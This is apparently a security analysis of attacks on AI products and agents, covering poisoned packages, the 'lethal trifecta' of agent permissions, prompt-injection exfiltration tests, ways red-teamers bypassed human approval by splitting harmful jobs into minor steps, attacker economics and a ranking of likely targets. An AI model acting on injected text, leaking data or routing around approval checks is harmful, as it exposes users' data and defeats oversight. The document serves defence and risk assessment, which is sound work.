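The result depends heavily on p, and 1% is only an illustration. If p is 0.01%, the chance of at least one bad component among 200 is about 2%. If p is 8%, roughly the share of malicious skills that Koi counted on ClawHub in February, 50 skills picked at random would include a bad one 98.5% of the time. Pellow doesn't pick at random, and there seems to be no good estimate of p for the mix of components an ordinary company uses.

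The formula also treats components as independent, which they often aren't. Several AI frameworks install LiteLLM as a dependency, so one attack on it could reach a company by several routes. Suppose Pellow's 200 components come from 20 publishers with ten each, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's account compromises all ten. If each publisher has a 1% chance of being taken over, the chance of at least one compromised component falls from 86.6% to 18.2%. The average number of compromised components is still two, because a year with any compromise is less likely but now involves at least ten components.

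Finally, a bad component has to reach something valuable to do harm, but the formula gives a hostile package on an isolated machine with no keys the same weight as one inside the gateway.

### Permissions that combine

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Suppose Pellow's assistant can look up orders, read web pages and send email. Each permission looks reasonable when Pellow reviews it alone. With all three, a stranger could put a sentence on a web page that makes the assistant email them customers' addresses. This attack would fail if the assistant read no outside text, had no access to orders, or had no way to send information out.

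An attacker steers the agent through prompt injection, but what the attacker can gain depends on the combination of tools the agent has. More generally, Chu points out that an agent can cause harm through a series of actions, each of which it has permission to take.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) looked for the three abilities in 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. Running the tools confirmed that 1,062 had at least one. That is probably an undercount, because many servers needed accounts or software that the researchers couldn't set up. They found 128 servers that could bring in outside content, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data out, but only two that could do all three. Reviewing servers one at a time would therefore reveal two complete paths for stealing data, while choosing one server for each ability gives about 1.9 million combinations.

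Most of those combinations would be useless to an attacker. The researchers built ten chains from popular tools and attacked each one ten times, with human approval switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which the model had little reason to use together.

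The results also depended on the model. On a chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked the data in 45 of 60. This kind of theft therefore requires both a dangerous combination of permissions and a model that follows the attacker's text. A resistant model helps less against a hostile tool, which can copy whatever the assistant passes to it.

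### What autonomy adds

An agent is more autonomous if it does more between human decisions. The most obvious effect is that people have fewer chances to stop a harmful action.

Longer runs also give an attacker more opportunities. If each step has a 0.1% chance of bringing in something hostile, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1% in a ten-step task and 63% in a thousand-step task, again assuming the steps are independent. An early mistake can also affect every later step.

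An agent that works overnight needs credentials it can use while no one is supervising it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests granting each permission only when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards, but acknowledges that this works poorly for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. The easy alternative is to leave the permission in place, but then an attacker who steals the credentials or hijacks the agent can use it at any time.

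Autonomy also lets attackers do damage faster. If an employee takes 30 seconds to approve each of Pellow's refunds, a hijacked assistant can issue at most 120 an hour. An assistant that needs no approval and takes two seconds per refund could issue 1,800 in the same time.

Test attacks on real products give this argument some support. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that, over a year of such tests, the weakness its testers exploited most consistently was the ability to bypass human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests, influenced whether the system asked for approval at all, or split a harmful job into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several tests, once someone had started the agent, an outside input led to stolen data or lateral movement with no further human action.

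Microsoft doesn't say how many tests it ran or how often they succeeded, and it has no comparison group of less autonomous agents. The Frontier Model Forum brief draws on discussions with security experts and contains no measurements. Neither source can show how much risk an extra hour of unattended work adds.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that tools and autonomy vastly enlarge the attack surface, and propose measures such as the time it takes to contain an attack, but they don't measure how much the attack surface grows. When Chu classified papers, only 9 of the 144 classifications were for slow attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers or the systems that oversee them. Long unattended runs probably matter most for attacks like these.

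### Whether isolation can keep up

These arguments have four plausible replies. Experiments support two of them, that isolation can cut links faster than new features add them and that little is lost by removing careless human approval. There is partial evidence for the third, that automated defenders will keep pace. The fourth, the case for central services, rests on individual incidents.

Dividing a system into isolated groups reduces the number of possible links between its parts. Twelve parts that can all connect to one another have 66 possible links, while three separate groups of four have only 18 in total. Adding a thirteenth part would create 12 new possible links in the open system and four in the divided one. Cutting links between agents also makes it harder for an attack to keep spreading.

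Maloyan and Namiot measured what isolation costs. "Attack success" in the table is for attacks that crossed from one server to another.

| Data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation stopped most of the attacks, but the agents also failed at about a third of the tasks they could otherwise do. Many useful jobs require moving data from one tool to another, so isolation would block some real work too. Asking the user for confirmation looks like a good compromise if users read the requests. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation was much less effective, and 47.2% of attacks still succeeded.

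A company can also isolate agents more selectively. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes a rule that no agent may have all three of Willison's abilities at once. Pellow's assistant could keep reading strangers' emails and looking up orders if it could reply only to the address on the order. It would lose very little, because it rarely has a good reason to write to anyone else. Selective isolation seems more likely to last in practice because it interferes less with people's work, though Maloyan and Namiot didn't test it.

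### Central services and automated defenders

If thousands of companies use one hosted service, its owner can fix a flaw for all of them at once. The companies don't have to notice or install the fix, as they would with software on their own servers. When Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's interface leaked part of its models, OpenAI changed it for every customer.

But the same arrangement puts many customers' data and credentials within one intruder's reach. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke all of Drift's tokens on a single day, but they had to do so because one intruder had been able to use the tokens of hundreds of organisations. There seems to be no study of whether the faster repairs that central services make possible outweigh the larger breaches they allow.

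Defenders can also use automation to act faster. Hugging Face's alert-sorting model detected the July intruders, but only after a weekend, so a fast detector is of limited use if it doesn't raise an alarm in time. Checking each action before it happens avoids that delay, and there is some data on this approach.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company's coding agent now, by default, sends each action to an automated check instead of asking the user to approve commands. The check blocks actions that look destructive or would send data somewhere it shouldn't go. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test several models against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack worked on the current Claude models in auto mode.

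That is weak evidence for the automated check, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, which left hardly anything to stop. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex are more informative, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automated review. Automated review therefore seems to stop many attacks as fast as an agent can attempt them. These tests don't show whether it would also stop an attacker who kept adapting to it.

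### What human approval is worth

The argument that more autonomy widens the attack surface assumes that every human approval is a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum brief warns that approvals people click through create only an "illusion of oversight". Anthropic's data suggests that this is often the case, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. However, most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

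In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Keeping the testers alongside the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the automated check alone.

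Anthropic sells the product and benefits from fewer interruptions. The testers worked on a practice project where they had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own code might read more carefully. But many don't seem to want to, since 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

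Replacing routine approvals with an automated check therefore seems to do little harm, but some decisions should still go to a person. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Their reasons may be unrelated to security, but they do read the plans and engage when a decision is worth their time. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

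Microsoft recommends basing the text of approval requests on what the tools will actually do, because a hijacked agent can describe its own actions misleadingly. It also recommends requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and showing each part of a combined action separately.

None of this deals with long runs or standing credentials. Auto mode replaces a weak checkpoint, but it also lengthens unattended runs, because it is partly meant to let Claude work for longer without interruption. Even a careless approver slows an attacker down. An employee who approves every refund without reading it still keeps Pellow's hijacked assistant to 120 refunds an hour, so Pellow should set a limit on refunds before removing her from the process.

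## Which parts attackers are likely to exploit next

A refund limit is easy to add, but Pellow can't protect all ten of its trust boundaries equally well, so it has to guess which ones attackers will try. So far, attackers have concentrated on a few. Criminals steal and resell model access on a large scale, while nobody has publicly confirmed a triggered backdoor in a widely used model. Research on the economics of cybercrime helps explain the difference.

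### How attackers choose

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that defending against every possible attack makes sense for some high-security systems but not for protecting two billion internet users from crime. Criminals have limited gains and must make a profit on average after their costs. Their methods must also scale, so they need either a very low cost per extra victim or a cheap way to find the victims worth attacking.

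A simple formula captures the argument:

profit = N × (p × G − c) − F

N is the number of targets, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a successful attempt, c is the cost of each attempt, and F is the cost of building the attack.

Suppose a poisoned package costs $20,000 to prepare and reaches 50,000 machines at almost no extra cost. If one machine in 1,000 yields something worth $2,000, the attacker makes $80,000. Now suppose another attacker plants false refund notes in companies' assistants, and has to spend $1,000 studying each company first. If one attempt in five works and brings in $2,000, each attempt earns $400 on average and loses $600. This attacker needs victims worth more than $5,000 each. (All these figures are invented.)

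*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* likewise concludes that attackers who work on victims one at a time need victims of above-average value, and can find them only if that value is visible and concentrated in a few places. AI gateways fit that description unusually well. Gibson (2026) reports in *Security threats to look out for in 2027* that the security company TrendAI found more than 23,000 LiteLLM servers exposed to the internet. One gateway can hold the keys to several providers.

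Attackers also save money by reusing exploits they already have. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that the fixed cost of building an exploit makes criminals put off building new ones. Consistent with this theory, mass attackers in their data mostly used one vulnerability per version of a program, preferred vulnerabilities that were easy to exploit, and were slow to adopt new ones.

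This is consistent with attackers using only a small share of known vulnerabilities. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) found evidence of real attacks for about 5.5% of the roughly 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. The true share must be higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but even if it were twice as high, attackers would have left almost nine in ten unused.

Five criteria follow from this work, and attacks on AI products differ widely on each:

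- Payoff: a thief can use or sell a provider key the same day, but a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish earns nothing.
- Cost: the Langflow attack of March 2026 took one web request, while the most effective agent backdoor in tests took about 500,000 poisoned documents.
- Reliability: hostile hooks worked in 77% of test runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ran the harmful code from poisoned skills 2.3% of the time.
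- Reach: the malicious LiteLLM packages had more than 119,000 downloads in March 2026, while the flaw in Mittwald's connector compromised 56 projects.
- Chance of being caught: researchers spotted two malicious Python packages within two hours, but the same attacker's cloned skills stayed up for 22 days in July 2026.

The economics apply less to attackers who don't need a quick profit. A state that wants a rival's weights, or a developer that wants to copy a model, can spend far more on one target than a criminal could earn back from it.

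### Whether cheap AI labour changes the calculation

AI can lower both the cost of building an attack and the cost of each attempt. If an agent could study a company for $50 instead of $1,000, the attacker with the false refund notes would make $350 per attempt instead of losing $600. Cheaper labour per victim would help the attacker with the poisoned package much less, because that attack already costs almost nothing per victim. So cheap AI labour should help tailored attacks most, including many of the attacks on memory and agents that now seem to take too much effort.

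There is also evidence that exploits are getting easier to build. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check that its exploits worked. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

The same report described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had built with AI. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) The exploit bypassed the second login factor on a web administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. But it worked only with a valid password, so attackers still needed to steal credentials.

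Attacks are also getting faster. TrendAI cites a November FBI report on an attacker who used the ARTEX framework to go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes AI's effect on attackers who previously lacked the people for large operations.

AI does much less to raise the payoff. Someone still has to sell the stolen keys or collect the ransom. Using AI also costs money, and The National CIO Review reports that attackers steal access when buying it costs too much. In *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, written for the security company Fortinet, Manky (2026) writes that criminals will adopt AI services partly based on whether they get useful results at an attractive cost. He adds that these services don't always work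 as advertised.

The older finding that attackers are slow to use new vulnerabilities now looks doubtful, since the first attack on Langflow's public workflows came within 20 hours. But other Langflow flaws went unused for months. The finding that attackers reuse familiar methods has held up better. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July relied mostly on stolen credentials once they were inside.

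The small share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is also less reassuring than it was. Kaspersky, another security company, reports a surge in flaws found by AI, most of which carry little or no risk of exploitation (Gibson, 2026, *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027*). If published flaws tripled and exploited flaws doubled, the exploited share would fall from 5.5% to 3.7%, but Pellow would face twice as many exploited flaws and have more harmless ones to sort through.

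### Where defence is thin

Defences against attacks on agents are mostly unproven. Of the 278 attack-defence pairings with test results, Truong-Le and colleagues rated protection strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Nobody had tested the other 382 pairings, though some may include good defences.

Most of the proposed safeguards also work only at the start of an attack. Of the 452 in the review, 247 are for preventing an attack, 141 for detecting one, 48 for containing the damage, 14 for repair, and two for recovery.

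The figure for recovery probably overstates the gap. Companies already revoke credentials and restore backups after ordinary break-ins, so researchers writing about agents have little reason to propose these steps again. The two coders agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time, so some may be in the wrong group. But repair and recovery together account for only 16 of the 452 safeguards, and research on cleaning a poisoned memory would help because backups don't fully solve that problem.

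Chu found a different gap, in slow attacks on the upper three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance). These attacks make up six of the survey's 28 combinations of layer and speed but only 6.3% of its classifications, compared with 21% if the classifications were spread evenly. Seven combinations had no published defence, including both kinds of slow attack on outside components.

Chu was the only coder. The share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the assumptions, but this can't reveal whether Chu misunderstood the categories. The search also left out most security conference talks and companies' advisories, where practitioners often report this kind of attack first. A gap in research doesn't attract criminals unless they can make money by exploiting it. Slow attacks on groups of agents are poorly studied partly because few companies yet run groups of agents worth attacking.

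### How last year's forecast turned out

Security companies publish forecasts every autumn. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* came out in November 2025, so we can now compare it with a year of events.

| Forecast for 2026 | What happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI as a matter of course | Google's chief threat analyst said in September that all of them probably do | Probably right |
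| Attackers use agents to automate and scale attacks | One criminal's agents compromised thousands of credentials in six hours | Right |
| Prompt injection moves on to large-scale data theft and sabotage | Recorded incidents stayed relatively few | Mostly wrong so far |
| Employees' unapproved agents expose company data | An employee's AI tool gave an intruder a way into Vercel | Right in at least one case |
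| Researchers may discuss direct attacks on models more | Developers reported copying campaigns with millions of exchanges | Understated |
| Nothing on poisoned AI packages in the AI chapter | Attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March and October, and agent-framework in November | Missed |
| Nothing on stolen model access in the AI chapter | LLMjacking cost some victims $1 million | Missed |

The conclusion about attackers' use of AI relies partly on Google, which also made the forecast. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, an analyst at Google.

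The forecast was more accurate about how attackers would work than about which parts of AI products they would attack. It predicted that criminals and Chinese state groups would go through third-party suppliers, but didn't apply this to AI software. Less than five months later, attackers used this approach on AI software in the first LiteLLM attack. In May, Google's threat researchers reported that the group behind that attack was trying to get from compromised AI software into wider networks for ransomware and extortion.

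The forecast was also late on model copying. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that Google saw copying attempts increase in the last quarter of 2025, the quarter when it published the forecast.

Vague wording makes other predictions hard to check. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, Google's summary, Greenberg (2025) predicted a "significant rise" in attacks on companies' AI systems but gave no figure that could prove the prediction wrong. Fortinet predicted that greater automation and specialisation would make criminals more efficient in 2026. It found that events supported this, but the prediction was so broad that events in any year probably would have.

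### What forecasters expect for 2027

Google (2026) published its analysis for 2027 on 11 November. According to the Thai news site Post Today (2026), Google Cloud's Steve Ledzian expects two main trends. The table lists them alongside predictions from three other security companies.

| Company | How attacks will change | Which parts of AI products are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fully autonomous frameworks will need only a target, and attack tools will be stealthier | Neither trend singles out a part |
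| TrendAI | AI will run whole intrusions with existing criminal tools | AI credentials, and company AI systems as targets for extortion |
| Kaspersky | Attacks by agents will become commonplace, often with open models that no provider controls | AI-written code that nobody has reviewed |
| Fortinet | Attackers will exploit newly published flaws sooner | Agents with broad permissions |

All four companies sell security products, and frightening forecasts help sell them. They agree that agents will run more attacks, but they all watched the same incidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Kaspersky's Vladislav Tushkanov is the most modest and calls exact predictions even a year ahead "nearly impossible".

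TrendAI's predictions are the easiest to check. It expects criminal markets to price compromised systems by their AI access by the end of 2027. It also expects abusing stolen AI access to overtake cryptocurrency mining as the most common way to profit from a hacked cloud account. Google's investigators expect much the same.

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body with no commercial interest in the forecast, published an assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027. It listed supply-chain attacks and software vulnerabilities alongside prompt injection as ways into AI systems, which was a better guide to 2026 than Google's AI chapter. It also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In British government assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%.

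The Hugging Face break-in casts doubt on that second judgement, though it began as a company's test of its own models. Whether the judgement was wrong depends on how "advanced" and "attack" are defined.

### A ranking of the likely targets

The ranking below is a judgement of how much harm attacks on each part seem likely to do by the end of 2028 to companies that build or use AI products. Each row covers attacks that begin with that part, so a key stolen through a poisoned package counts under packages.

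| Where the attack begins | Used in the wild | Cost | Payoff | Defence | Likely change by the end of 2028 | What would prove the rank wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen credentials and model access | Widely | Low | High and quick | Good where companies use it | More theft aimed at AI keys | LLMjacking cases fall throughout 2027 |
| 2. Packages and release pipelines | Repeatedly in 2026 | Medium | High, from many victims at once | Good against malware found quickly | More attacks, with malware that waits | A year without a malicious release of a major AI package |
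| 3. Exposed AI servers | Widely | Low | Medium to high | Good but often neglected | Faster attacks on new flaws | CISA lists no newly exploited AI server flaws in 2027 |
| 4. Skills, connectors and hooks | Several campaigns | Low | Medium, rising with agents' permissions | Weak, especially against plain text | The largest increase | No large theft through one by the end of 2028 |
| 5. Copying through a model's interface | Widely, against a few developers | Medium | High for a competitor | Partial | More disguised accounts | Developers report far fewer exchanges than in 2026 |
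| 6. Memory and document stores | Mostly for advertising | Low to medium | Uncertain | Partial, and costly to use | Some increase as agents handle money | Several companies confirm large losses |
| 7. Model files | A few campaigns | Low | Medium | Good if companies isolate new models | Little change | A trusted publisher's account infects thousands |
| 8. Messages between agents | No confirmed spread between companies | Medium | Uncertain | Barely tested | Perhaps a first real outbreak | An outbreak crosses many companies |
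| 9. Weights of leading models | A few leaks of lesser models | Very high | Very high, mainly for states | Untested in public | Little visible change | A leading developer confirms a theft |
| 10. Training data | Propaganda, but no confirmed triggered backdoor | High for a useful backdoor | Low for criminals | Uncertain | Little change | Someone finds a triggered backdoor in a popular model |
| 11. Chips and traffic patterns | Known mainly from laboratories | High | Low for criminals | Available, at some cost in speed | Little change | A confirmed attack on a real company |

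This order suits a company like Pellow. A leading AI developer would put copying and weight theft much higher, because it has more to lose from them and its attackers include governments.

Skills and connectors come fourth because they have caused few confirmed losses so far. But attacks on them seem likely to grow fastest, because skills and connectors are easy to publish, scanners are poor at detecting malicious instructions written in plain language, and companies keep giving agents more permissions. TrendAI found that more than 3,000 of the exposed LiteLLM servers had MCP turned on, so a single break-in could reach the connected tools as well as the models.

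This prediction is uncertain because registries could slow the growth by checking every update. Agent developers may also restrict what a newly installed skill can access, which would reduce what attackers gain even if the scanners stayed poor.

Cheap AI labour could change memory poisoning's rank more than any other attack's. Memory poisoning is sixth partly because an attacker has to learn how each company works, and an AI agent could do that research.

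### The case that attackers will stay with ordinary credential theft

Many investigators would object that the lower rows hardly matter, because criminals already have easier methods. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026 Report* blames "persistent systemic failures" for the vast majority of breaches. Compromised identities were behind 83% of the compromises in Google's cloud figures. Mandiant ranks exploited vulnerabilities first among the ways attackers get into organisations of all kinds, but those are hardly new either.

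Criminals can also profit from the popularity of AI without attacking an AI product. By May 2026 Kaspersky had counted more than 92,000 attacks with malicious or unwanted programs disguised as popular AI agents and services, including Claude, Cursor and ChatGPT. These attacks work for the same reasons as any fake download, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about AI models.

This objection is largely right, which is why stolen credentials rank first. But it conflates how attackers get in with what they steal. Password-stealing programs already search for configuration files that contain keys to paid AI services, but attackers still have to get those programs onto a machine. The cloned skills delivered such a program. An investigator could accurately record that case as credential theft, even though the victim's mistake was trusting a skill.

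We could test the two accounts against each other if investigators published how each thief first got in. If skills, connectors and poisoned memories together were behind fewer than, say, one in 20 thefts of AI credentials by the end of 2028, the fourth and sixth rows would both be too high.

### The case that prompt injection will remain the main route

Google Cloud's forecast called prompt injection "low-cost, high-reward", and OWASP ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications. Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by sending many emails. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, 0.09% of attacks on its latest models succeeded without the automated check. If that rate held for real emails, which it may not, 900 of every million malicious emails would succeed.

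The low number of recorded incidents may also understate the risk. A hijacked agent uses its legitimate permissions, so a theft can look like ordinary work in the logs. Many companies also run older or cheaper models that are much worse at resisting hijacking than the latest ones.

But a successful injection leads to theft only if the agent can access something valuable and send it out. If one in 100 of those 900 agents met both conditions, a million emails would yield nine thefts. A poisoned package avoids this problem because its code can search every infected machine without having to manipulate a model.

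Attackers have already combined prompt injection with malicious code. Mandiant found that TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM attack, used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners. ITPro reports that the group also poisoned package descriptions so that assistants would recommend malicious dependencies. The injected text helped spread or hide malicious code, which could then steal data.

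Prompt injection therefore seems more likely to grow as a step in larger attacks than as the whole attack. A theft from hundreds of companies that relied only on planted text, without malicious code or stolen passwords, would be strong evidence against this view.

The combinations also make any ranking less clear-cut than a table suggests. In the hijacked coding session that Mandiant investigated, the AI assistant recommended a poisoned package, and the attacker then released a self-copying worm into about 100 of a software company's code repositories. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which another employee installed.
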